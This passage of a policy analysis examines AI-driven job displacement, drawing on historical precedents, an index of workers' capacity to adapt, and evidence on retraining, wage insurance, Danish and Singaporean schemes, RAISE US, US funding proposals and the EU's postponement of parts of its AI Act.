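By 2019 the exposed zones had gained jobs overall, but a smaller share of their residents were working. This can happen when the population grows faster than the number of jobs. For example, a town that goes from 1,000 adults and 700 jobs to 1,050 adults and 720 jobs gains 20 jobs, but its employment rate falls from 70% to under 69%.

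Workers moving out of manufacturing accounted for less than 6% of the growth in other jobs. Most of the recovery came from people who had been under 18 in 2000 and from immigrants taking their first American job. They worked mainly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, often in relatively low-wage industries. NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* also reports that employment of native-born Black and white residents declined even as total employment grew.

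The factory workers also became less likely to take a job in another zone. Autor and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including family ties, lack of money, cheaper housing in declining towns, and the possibility that other places were also doing badly. By 2019, workers who started in high-paying manufacturing industries had regained their employment rate, but more of them worked in lower-paying industries. Most of the original workers kept working, but on average they did not fully recover their earnings. They tended to stay in the same towns, and Autor and colleagues found that other people filled the new jobs.

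In both the telephone and trade cases, the next generation found work, as did newcomers in the trade case. But many of the people who lost the original jobs were still worse off ten years or more later. A government that counts only jobs could miss these losses and judge both recoveries successful.

The cases also have limits as a guide to AI. The trade figures compare more exposed places with less exposed ones, so they leave out any effect China's exports had on the whole country. Automatic telephone switching replaced workers in one narrow occupation, while AI may affect many at once.

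### Which workers could cope with losing their job

Some workers lose much more than others when their job disappears. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, try to identify them in advance. Their index covers 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of American workers, and scores each on adaptive capacity, the means to get through a job change at low cost. It has four components:

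- **Savings.** Manning and Aguirre take the median worker's wealth in each occupation, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt. Savings let people pay their bills and search for longer. The evidence that this leads to better pay in the next job is weak, so savings mainly prevent hardship.
- **Transferable skills.** People lose less if other occupations need what they already know. In one estimate that Manning and Aguirre cite, a ten-point increase in transferability goes with earnings losses that are 1% to 4% smaller.
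- **Geographic density.** More workers per square mile usually means more employers within reach. A Swedish study found population density to be among the best predictors of how much people lose.
- **Age.** Older workers are less likely to retrain, move or change occupation. Americans aged 55 to 64 who had lost a job were 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44. The index therefore gives a lower score to occupations in which more workers are 55 or older.

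To combine the four components, Manning and Aguirre express each as the number of standard deviations above or below the average, reversing the sign for age. They then take the mean of the four numbers and rank the occupations by the result. A score of 15% means that the average worker in the occupation has more adaptive capacity than 15% of American workers.

Payroll and timekeeping clerks score exactly that. Financial and investment analysts have the same AI exposure, 50%, but score 99%. The example below uses invented numbers to show how a clerical and a professional occupation can end up so far apart:

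| Component | Clerical occupation | Professional occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| Transferable skills | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Geographic density | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Age, with sign reversed | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Mean | −0.5 | +0.6 |

The professionals in this example are older than average, but their savings and location more than offset this. Among real occupations that are highly exposed, accountants and computer programmers have plenty of savings but only moderate scores, because their skills are relatively specialised or their workers are older.

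US workers in the jobs most exposed to AI are generally better prepared than average to adapt to losing them, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in occupations in the lowest quarter for that capacity. Of these 6.1 million, 86% are women, and many are secretaries or office clerks.

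The size of the vulnerable group is uncertain. In the book-chapter version of their study, Manning and Aguirre estimate it at 3.3 million workers, or 2.5% of the workforce in their sample, although they identify the same kinds of clerical work in both versions.

These workers are also spread more evenly across the country than factory workers were. They make up 3.1% to 5.2% of employment in 90% of American metropolitan and smaller urban areas, with the highest shares in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois. AI may therefore be less likely than Chinese imports to ruin particular towns. But a payroll clerk who can't find work in Springfield may not do much better by moving if employers everywhere are cutting the same jobs.

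### Where the index could mislead

Both historical cases support parts of the index. Older telephone operators fared worst, and factory workers who had started on high pay recovered better than those on low pay. But most of the evidence behind the index comes from people who lost jobs while related occupations were still hiring. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that if AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of available jobs may matter more than a worker's characteristics.

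Manning and Aguirre measure how transferable each occupation's skills are. They score how similar those skills are to the skills of every other occupation, on a scale that runs up to one. They then average the scores, giving more weight to occupations that employ many people and are officially projected to grow.

Suppose payroll clerks could move to two million other clerical jobs, which have a skill similarity of 0.9 to their current work, or to two million care jobs, which have a similarity of 0.4. The average similarity is 0.65. If AI then eliminated half of the clerical jobs, the average would fall only to about 0.57. If half of the care jobs disappeared too, it would return to 0.65. The average measures how well a worker's skills fit the jobs that exist, but not how many jobs there are or how many people are competing for them.

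The final score has a similar weakness because it is a ranking. If every worker's prospects became twice as bad, the order would stay the same and half of the workforce would still be above the median. The 26.5 million people are better placed than most Americans to change jobs, but they might still not find a new job.

Averaging four components also lets a strength in one hide a weakness in another. Savings might support an analyst comfortably for two years, but they don't create job openings. Workers in the same occupation differ too. Manning and colleagues contrast a 30-year-old computer network architect in San Francisco, who has worked in several industries, with a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market.

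The index still seems useful for deciding whom to help first when job losses are limited, but much less suited to predicting how many people would recover from a general fall in demand for office work. It also treats older age, but not youth, as a disadvantage, while the most discussed evidence about AI so far concerns people at the start of their careers.

### What AI has done to employment so far

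In a 2025 Stanford paper known as "Canaries", Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment had fallen more for young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI than for those in other occupations. Among older workers, exposure made little difference. In their August 2026 update, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement.

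A review by Brookings, an American research institute, compares this result with others that differ from it. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag used a government household survey and found that unemployment had risen less among workers in highly exposed occupations. The survey's sample is too small to give reliable estimates for narrow age groups, so it could miss a problem that affects only people in their early twenties. If researchers classify people by their last occupation, unemployment figures can also miss graduates who never got a first job as a programmer.

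Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. This is a serious objection to blaming AI for the start of the decline. AI could still have contributed later, by giving employers who had already stopped hiring a reason not to resume.

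Remote work is another possible explanation for young people losing ground in jobs exposed to AI. Many of these jobs can be done from home, and companies may have hired too many people for them during the pandemic. Managers may also be reluctant to hire beginners they would have to train remotely. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing remote and in-person jobs with similar AI exposure. If young people were losing ground only in the remote jobs, AI would be a less likely cause.

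Danish records allow a more direct comparison because researchers can link people's AI use to their pay. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers with official data. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. However, their data end in 2024, before capable AI agents became common, and an average across existing workers is weak evidence about people whom employers never hired.

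Brookings reports that the mix of occupations in the United States has shifted at about the same pace as it did after commercial computers and the commercial internet arrived, and that the pace has not increased since ChatGPT's release. Company announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs, because a chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to attribute layoffs to AI than admit the mistake.

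These results make it unlikely that AI has caused mass job loss so far. The gap for young workers is harder to dismiss because it appears in the most detailed American data, but its cause is still disputed.

### How to recognise a failing recovery

A decline in one occupation does not by itself show that recovery is failing. The number of young telephone operators fell by 50% to 80%, far more than the 19% gap in the Stanford data, but young women's overall employment rate held up. Judging recovery requires knowing whether the people who would have become junior programmers or payroll clerks are working elsewhere, and what they earn.

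Recovery would be failing if each new group of school-leavers and graduates had lower employment rates or starting pay than the last, including those who had avoided occupations exposed to AI. A recession can cause the same pattern for a few years. The pattern would be more worrying if it continued while the economy was growing and employers could easily afford to hire.

In the 1920s and 1930s, employers responded to the available workers by hiring secretaries in industries that had never employed them. If companies now give AI newly created tasks as well as existing ones, young people won't be able to recover as the telephone generation did. Statistics agencies could watch for this by counting the people who find work in occupations that are new to an industry.

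Another test is how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. If financial analysts with large savings and transferable skills start taking as long as payroll clerks, the likely problem is a shortage of jobs. Slow progress among the clerks alone would be a weaker sign, because displaced workers have often done badly even when the next generation did well. Three bad years would not prove that AI is different, since places exposed to Chinese imports took more than ten years to regain their jobs. But if three graduating classes in a row could not find work in any field, that would be a reason to act without waiting ten years.

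## What retraining and income support achieve

Governments usually offer displaced workers retraining, income support or both. Retraining is meant to qualify a former payroll clerk, for example, for another job, and income support is meant to cover her rent until she finds one. The United States has funded training for unemployed people since the Great Depression. Evaluations of its programmes have found results ranging from no effect to pay rises of about a third.

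### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Most US federal training now comes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which also pays for help with job searches. About 70% of people who left its core programmes in 2023 had a job in the second and fourth quarters afterwards. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, points out that this figure has no comparison group. Many might have found work anyway.

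Earnings can mislead even more, because people tend to enrol just after a bad spell. Suppose that some payroll clerks earned $10,000 a quarter until their employer cut their hours. Half of them take a course and the other half only look for work:

| | Quarter before the course | One year after the course | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who took the course | $4,000 | $8,500 | +$4,500 |
| Clerks who only looked for work | $4,000 | $7,500 | +$3,500 |
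| Difference | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A before-and-after comparison would attribute a gain of $4,500 a quarter in earnings to the course, but $3,500 of that is a recovery the course did not cause. Economists call the fall in earnings before enrolment the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in 1978.

Even $1,000 may be too high an estimate of the course's effect. The clerks who enrolled may have been more determined than the others and might have reached $8,000 without any help, in which case the course added only $500. The estimate can also be too low if caseworkers send people on courses because they are struggling to find work.

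A randomised trial avoids both errors by assigning applicants to groups at random, so on average the groups differ only in what the programme offers them. Without a trial, researchers often match each trainee with a similar person who didn't train. They can match on age, schooling and past pay, but rarely on motivation, because official databases don't record it.

### Trials of federal training

The first big American trial, the National JTPA Study, tested a programme for disadvantaged workers between 1987 and 1992 by randomly assigning about 20,000 applicants at 16 sites. Howard Bloom and colleagues, who published the main results in 1997, found that adult women's earnings rose by roughly 10% over 30 months, while young people gained nothing. Jacobs summarises the result as no significant improvement in employment or earnings, which overlooks the women's gains.

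A later trial covered the Workforce Investment Act, WIOA's predecessor. The evaluators divided jobseekers into three groups. One could use every service, one could use everything except funded training, and one could use only basic services such as job listings. One-to-one counselling raised employment and earnings. Adding an offer of funded training had no positive effect within 30 months.

This is the best evidence on the ordinary federal system, and it is discouraging. But many people in the other two groups found training elsewhere, so the trial measured what federal money added to the training people would have got anyway, and the courses themselves may still have been useful. Thirty months is also a short time to judge a course that may have taken a year.

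### Whether the gains from trade assistance last

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered training and longer unemployment benefits to Americans who lost jobs because of foreign trade. Congress created it in 1962 and let it lapse for new applicants in 2022. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) examines it as a precedent for AI, partly because research links the failure to help displaced workers to the rise of right-wing populism.

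Evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) have reached different results. A national study matched TAA participants with similar displaced workers. Participants were less likely to have a job in the first two years, probably because many were studying, and four years after losing their jobs they still earned slightly less than the matched workers.

Benjamin Hyman, an economist now at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found a more favourable result in 2018. Government investigators decided whether each group of laid-off workers qualified for TAA, and some approved more petitions than others. Chance largely determined which investigator a group got, so Hyman used this variation in place of a randomised trial. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although their annual earnings were no longer higher by the end of the decade.

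Hyman's result deserves more weight because an investigator's leniency is unrelated to how motivated the workers are. It applies most directly to borderline petitions, which a stricter investigator would have rejected. The fading matters less than it may seem, because a clerk who is $50,000 better off after ten years has gained a lot, even if her former colleagues earn as much as she does by then.

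### Training for a particular industry

The best results come from programmes that prepare people for jobs in one industry. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz et al., 2022) reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes, including Per Scholas, which trains New Yorkers for jobs in information technology. Participants earned 12% to 34% more than applicants randomly assigned not to take part. In some programmes the gains lasted for years.

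Unlike ordinary courses, these programmes work with employers who are hiring, and teach skills that lead to a certificate other employers also recognise. They also help with problems such as transport and childcare, and often stay in touch after the trainee starts work. Katz and colleagues found that most of the gain came from better-paid jobs in industries that the trainees would have struggled to enter, and less from a higher chance of having any job.

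The programmes also screen applicants for basic skills and motivation before the draw. The results may therefore not apply to the people they turned away, though the screening doesn't bias the trials, because both groups passed it. Most participants had low wages to begin with, whereas a 58-year-old clerk who has just lost a steady salary has more pay to recover and fewer years in which to use a new certificate.

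Jacobs adds an objection about scale. A programme that helps 100 people get good jobs may only change which 100 people get them. If employers were already short of technicians, the extra technicians fill vacancies. If they weren't, each trainee takes a job somebody else would have had. The trial will still look successful, because researchers don't track the people who missed out.

### Two studies of retraining and automation

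Two recent studies that use records from the same federal programmes seem to contradict each other. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) finds large gains from training for workers whose old jobs were highly exposed to AI. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) finds that the programmes rarely move participants into work that is harder to automate.

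Hyman and colleagues compare people who took WIOA-funded training with matched workers who received only job-search help. In the latest version of their paper, which covers 2012 to 2024, trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,000 a quarter more than their matches before 2020, and $3,000 more in 2022–2024. Most of this gain came from moving to less exposed occupations, and less from courses that teach people to work with AI. In the first version, from August 2025, the average gain for these workers was $1,470 a quarter over the whole period.

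An extra $3,000 a quarter would be a gain of around 30%, since the average trainee in that first version had earned about $40,000 a year before enrolling. That is close to the top of the range for the specialised programmes that Katz and colleagues reviewed, whereas the trial of ordinary federal training found no gain. Courses may have improved since the trial, employers short of staff may have been readier to hire trainees, or the matching may have missed some differences between the two groups. Only 22% of the training records in the August 2025 version had the occupation codes the researchers needed, although people with and without codes looked similar in other ways.

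Jacobs and Canedy cover everyone who completed a spell in the programmes, about 23 million spells in all, fewer than 5% of which involved formal training. They score each person's change of circumstances from −1 to 1, where zero means no change. Half of the score depends on pay, a quarter on whether the new job involves fewer routine mental tasks, and a quarter on whether it involves fewer routine manual tasks.

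The average score was 0.05, and nearly all of the improvement came from pay. About 27% of people returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. People with formal training did somewhat better. About 39% of them moved to jobs with less routine mental work and 29% to jobs with less routine manual work, compared with 22% of people without formal training. Jacobs and Canedy call this a slight increase, but the difference for mental work seems larger than that.

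Their data have a larger gap than Hyman and colleagues' data. They could calculate the full score for only 7.6% of formal trainees and 0.7% of everyone else. They also had to leave out people with no recorded pay afterwards, who probably did worst, so the true average is likely lower.

Both studies can be right, mainly because they count different people. Suppose 100 people enter the system and five take a course. Two of the five move to jobs less exposed to AI and earn $6,000 a quarter more than they otherwise would have. The other three earn $1,000 more. The average gain among the trainees is $3,000, and most of it comes from changing occupation, as Hyman and colleagues report. But the courses have moved only two of the 100 people into less exposed work, which fits Jacobs and Canedy's conclusion.

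The studies also define risky work differently. Hyman and colleagues measure how many of a job's tasks AI could do. Jacobs and Canedy count routine tasks, because they think older kinds of automation were the real threat in most of the years they studied. A payroll clerk who starts packing boxes in a warehouse has moved away from work AI could do but towards routine manual work, while a cashier who becomes a marketing assistant has moved away from routine manual work but towards work AI could do.

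A third difference helps to explain why the two sets of results moved in opposite directions. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the share of people with a positive score fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023, while Hyman and colleagues' estimate of the gain from training rose. Hyman and colleagues compare trainees with jobseekers who didn't train, so their estimate can rise either because trainees do better or because the others do worse.

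The low number of trainees may matter more for policy than the dispute over what training does for them. The type of training matters too. In Jacobs and Canedy's study, 71% of people in registered apprenticeships had a positive score, compared with 58% of those with no training. But the apprentices' average improvement in pay was no larger, and people who get apprenticeships may have better prospects to begin with. Apprenticeships made up only 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24.

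### Topping up a lower wage

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take one that pays less. TAA included a version for workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than $50,000 a year. It covered half of the fall in pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. A clerk whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 would have received $5,000 a year.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared displaced workers just above a scheme's age limit with those just below it. Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The extra tax they paid and the benefits they no longer claimed covered the cost of the scheme. An earlier Canadian trial offered displaced workers 75% of their lost pay for up to two years if they found a full-time job within six months, but this increased full-time work only slightly.

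Wage insurance has an advantage over training when nobody knows which jobs will last, because officials don't have to choose an occupation for each worker. Workers find their own jobs, and the payments make lower-paid ones easier to accept. But the payments stop after two years, while displaced workers often earn less for much longer, and those who don't find a job receive no payments.

### Denmark's combination

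Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily. In return, insured workers can claim up to 90% of their old pay for two years, but a cap makes the rate much lower for people on good salaries. Claimants must attend meetings at a job centre and take part in training or other programmes. The Danes call this combination "flexicurity".

Researchers have tested parts of national systems in randomised trials, though they cannot randomise a whole system. In 2005 and 2006, two Danish counties randomly assigned about half of the newly unemployed to earlier and more frequent meetings, a job-search course and compulsory activities. Brian Krogh Graversen and Jan van Ours found that the programme cut the typical spell of unemployment from 14 weeks to 11.5. They attributed this mainly to the meetings.

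Some of that success came from displacing other jobseekers. Pieter Gautier and colleagues compared these counties with the rest of Denmark and found that jobseekers who were not picked in the draw took longer to find work once the programme began. This is the effect Jacobs worries about, and it would get worse if thousands of clerks were looking for work at the same time.

Danish evidence on training is more favorable than the American average. Anders Humlum and colleagues (2023) relied on the fact that jobseekers are assigned to caseworkers more or less by chance, and some caseworkers send more people to classes than others. Classroom training raised employment by 25% two years after the job loss. The gains were larger for people whose old occupations had been moving abroad, the closest available parallel to occupations that AI is taking over. A simple comparison of trainees with other jobseekers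 would have made the classes look much less effective, because caseworkers tended to send people with poorer prospects.

### Singapore's training credits

Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which began in 2015, is meant to keep people learning before they lose their jobs. Citizens aged 25 and over received 500 Singapore dollars to spend on approved courses. In 2024 the government gave those aged 40 and over another 4,000. Since 2025 it has also paid them an allowance of up to 3,000 a month during full-time courses, which removes one of the main reasons older workers don't retrain.

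The Singapore government's usual figures count participants or report their satisfaction, but don't measure how much the courses raised pay. The most comparable trial took place in Switzerland in 2006, when Guido Schwerdt and colleagues gave training vouchers to about 2,400 randomly selected adults. Fewer than one in five used them. A year later, the vouchers had made no difference, on average, to earnings or employment. Singapore's newer payments are much larger and are meant for people changing careers, so they may do better, but a small credit for everyone looks like a weak response to mass displacement.

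### RAISE US

RAISE US, a non-profit started in June 2026, is the largest new American effort. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana, founded it. It began with more than $500 million, according to AP's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), and aims to raise $1 billion. Its backers include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Bank of America. Its advisers include the head of the AFL-CIO union federation and David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson, two economists who have researched job losses.

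Pilot projects are under way in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Arkansas is using an AI system to match students and jobseekers with training and employers. Maryland plans to expand a year of paid service for school-leavers into industries short of staff, such as health care. SAN's *Can Big Tech’s biggest AI disruptors ease the disruption?* reports that the pilots also include early tests of wage insurance. RAISE US wants employers to promise publicly that they will retrain workers instead of dismissing them. A New York Fed survey described by the Harvard Gazette (2025) found that many firms adopting AI were already retraining staff instead of laying them off, though this may not last.

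RAISE US says it will judge itself by whether people get stable, well-paid jobs and keep them. This is a better measure than enrolment, but like WIOA's 70% figure, it can't show whether the program made the difference unless the pilots include a comparison group. The pilots are also only months old, so they can't yet show whether anyone has kept a new job for a year.

The Decoder's *The companies most likely to automate your job* questions how independent RAISE US can be when many of its donors profit from the spread of AI. SAN makes Amazon the main example. Internal documents obtained by The New York Times described a plan to automate three-quarters of the company's operations and avoid hiring more than 600,000 people by 2033. Amazon can reply that it has paid to train hundreds of thousands of its own employees. RAISE US has arranged for only charities to fund its research arm. This helps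 protect the arm's independence, although one of RAISE US's charitable backers, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

Industry money could still pay for useful training. The greater risk is that donors will favour courses over measures that would cost them more, such as a tax on automation, and that politicians will treat the donations as a solution. RAISE US's $1 billion is about $160 for each of the 6.1 million highly exposed American workers whom Manning and Aguirre consider least able to adapt. It could train about 170,000 people at roughly $6,000 each, the cost of the specialised programmes in one of the trials that Katz and colleagues reviewed.

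### Proposals for public money

Federal training is small too. About 200,000 people a year receive WIOA training vouchers, at a total cost of $500 million. AP cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs in five years. At that upper figure, the vouchers would reach about 4% of the people affected each year.

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts current proposals into four kinds. "Brakes" slow automation, "steers" influence what employers and workers choose, "buffers" strengthen the safety net, and "shifts" change the place of paid work in society, for example through a shorter working week. A state law giving workers a right to retraining would be a steer, and longer unemployment benefits would be a buffer.

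In November 2026 the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group, published *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*. It argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for doing nothing, since some policies would help workers today. Gene Sperling and Jacob Leibenluft, who both served in the Obama and Biden administrations, have put prices on a plan to deal with AI job losses. Free Beacon's *Democrats Eye $46 Billion Welfare Spending Blowout to Combat AI ‘Dislocation’*, which is hostile to the plan, lists these sums:

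- $20 billion over five years for firms that avoid layoffs, for instance by reassigning staff or keeping their pay the same for a shorter week
- $15 billion to the states for career planning, more intensive training and help with other needs
- $10 billion over five years in grants for new approaches
- $1 billion over five years for faster statistics on the labour market.

The plan would also give people a right to career counselling, which did well in the federal trial. The plan's largest item has less evidence behind it, and some of the money would go to firms that would have kept their staff anyway. A government could limit this waste by starting with randomly selected applicants, but firms that weren't selected would complain.

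The Free Beacon's main objection is that Democrats may extend unemployment benefits to two years. It quotes the economist Greg Mankiw's point that people search less hard for work while benefits last. This is a real drawback. Wage insurance encourages people to find work because it pays only those who take a job. But the drawback of unemployment benefits is smaller when few jobs are available, and a clerk with no income may have to take the first job she sees. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that mass displacement would require other measures as well.

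Some plans try to deal with the uncertainty. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends collecting frequent data on AI use and job changes, and creating an assistance programme that could grow as losses mount. Senator Mark Kelly would pay for apprenticeships and other measures from a federal fund financed by the AI industry, according to his office. Unlike donations to RAISE US, this money would be under public control. All these plans depend on Congress acting in time.

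### If AI learns the new job first

The strongest objection to retraining is that AI may become able to do the new job while the worker is still training for it. Jacobs notes that people already tend to retrain from one occupation at risk of automation to another, because course organisers can't predict what employers will need several years ahead.

Suppose a former payroll clerk could take a shop job at $24,000 a year. She spends a year on a course instead, which costs her $24,000 in lost pay and $6,000 in fees. Her new job pays $36,000, so she needs two and a half years in it to recover the $30,000. If her employer replaces her with AI after two years, she is $6,000 worse off than if she had taken the shop job, and she has to start again three years older.

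Employers can shorten this wait by training people on the job. If the clerk earned $24,000 as an apprentice and paid no fees, she would have nothing to recover, and the employer would have a reason to check that the job would last. But an employer who doubted this wouldn't offer the apprenticeship. The clerk would learn something useful from that, but she would still need a job.

Workers can also train for jobs that AI can't easily do, and some already do. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 5% of those who completed formal training became registered nurses and another 5% became practical nurses. The largest share, 16%, became lorry drivers. Chatbots can't do that job, but self-driving systems might. Safer work may also pay badly. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of participants end up in support roles such as nursing assistant, with low wages and little prospect of promotion.

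Slow adoption is a more general reply. Even if a model passes the relevant tests on the day the clerk graduates, her course pays off if her employer takes more than two and a half years to replace her. Raimondo relies on this delay. In *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*, she told Chalfant that there is "a bit of time" because companies need to reorganise first. The delay helps less if firms stop hiring beginners early in adoption, because a new graduate is a beginner whatever her age.

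These replies suggest that governments should prefer short or paid training tied to an employer, and use wage insurance where nobody can tell which occupations are safe. Both still need employers who want to hire. If AI could do most of the jobs that a displaced worker might learn, the apprenticeships would disappear and wage insurance would have no new wage to top up. Jacobs and Canedy suggest direct income transfers for people whom training would not help. Transfers would pay the clerk's rent without anyone having to forecast the labour market, but they would also make her dependent on a state that no longer needed her work.

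## Whether laws and public institutions can change in time

A legislature has to pass a scheme to help displaced workers and officials have to be able to run it, and a country can do one well and the other badly. In March 2020 the US Congress created new unemployment benefits within days of the first mass layoffs, but some people who qualified waited months for their money. The European Union spent more than three years passing its AI Act, and two years later several member states still had no agency responsible for enforcing it.

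### Why rules fall behind

The economist Douglass North argued in *Economic Performance through Time* (1993) that long-run growth depends on "adaptive efficiency", which means having institutions flexible enough to survive shocks and change with them. In an earlier book, he wrote that this requires rules that encourage people to try different solutions and get rid of the ones that fail, in politics as well as in business.

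A government with adaptive efficiency might offer payroll clerks wage insurance in one region and classroom courses in another, compare the results after two years, and close the scheme that did worse. Closing it may be the hardest part, because people with bargaining power tend to write the formal rules to suit themselves, as North also observed. He admitted that nobody knows how to create adaptive efficiency quickly. The countries that have it took a long time to get there, which is discouraging if there are only a few years to adjust to AI.

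Regulators also face a problem of timing. David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, argues that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become slow and expensive. Suppose software that screens job applications has a feature that rejects older applicants. In the first year a regulator could easily ban the feature, but nobody knows what it does. Five years later the pattern is clear, but a ban is harder because employers have dismissed the staff who used to read the applications.

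The Collingridge dilemma is that by the time a technology's harms are clear, the technology is often hard to change. Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was inescapable. According to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), he proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. An employer could follow this advice by keeping a few people who can still screen job applications by hand.

Writers on technology law call the gap between fast inventions and slow rules the "pacing problem". *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) gives three causes: inventors keep combining existing technologies into new ones, people quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones, and governments have become more dysfunctional. Faster lawmaking would do little about that dysfunction if governments can't carry out the laws they already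 have.

### How the EU postponed part of its AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses of AI. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, companies must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they could finish.

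| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| June 2024 | Parliament and Council adopt it |
| February 2025 | First bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply; member states' deadline for naming authorities |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| July 2026 | Omnibus enters into force |
| August 2026 | Most transparency duties apply; original date for the main high-risk duties |
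| December 2026 | New bans apply |
| December 2027 | New date for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk systems in products such as lifts and toys |

The EU can evidently legislate quickly when a deadline is close. It took 38 months to adopt the original AI Act, but less than eight months to adopt the amendments proposed in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems would have applied.

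The EU had been much slower to prepare for enforcement. Each member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By mid-June, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had named both of the required authorities, 12 that had partly done so and six that had named none. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were also late.

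Supporters of the postponement see it as learning from experience. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late standards and missing authorities as reasons, and says that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs unjustifiably. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer cited in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most*, considers the original date practically impossible to meet. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said "This is not about backing down from the rules" when she presented the proposal, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

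The new bans are better evidence of learning. They cover AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. "Nudification" apps had spread since the EU adopted the Act, and legislators added the bans within about two years. They also tried to avoid banning image generators altogether, so a company that sells a general image generator complies if it takes reasonable and adequate measures to prevent such images.

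Critics think the EU yielded to pressure. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticizes the Commission for reopening the law before some of its main safeguards had applied, and without properly assessing the consequences. Companies may now treat the period before any new law applies as a second chance to weaken it. The amendments also reduce what companies must enter in a public register when they decide their own system isn't high-risk.

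Business groups had better access to the Commission than non-governmental organisations did. They accounted for 69% of Commission meetings in 2025, compared with 16% for non-governmental organisations, according to an analysis by two campaign groups that Soares (2026) cites in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the delay, since the standards were late. But Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that companies can comply without the standards. She thinks the missing authorities mattered more because nobody can enforce the law without them.

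The delay also lets more systems escape the high-risk duties. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers every copy of the same model, so a company could sell one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling that version for years. Software makers often update their products, which should limit the damage, but the exemption gives them a reason to put off changes, including improvements.

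Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, accepts that the Act needed changing but thinks the EU changed the wrong part. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that a single standard for healthcare, policing and education may be of little use in any of them, and that too few bodies are qualified to assess products under several laws at once. Delaying the Act's application solves neither problem. She does praise the ban on nudification apps because it deals with a specific, demonstrable harm.

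Both readings are partly right. Member states missed a deadline and received more time. Legislators learned that their own administration wasn't ready, and some delay was hard to avoid. But they can't have learned how well the high-risk duties protect people, because no company had yet had to obey them. They could also have gained time without exempting more systems, for instance by setting a separate, later deadline for older systems.

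### Fifty legislatures and a voluntary accord

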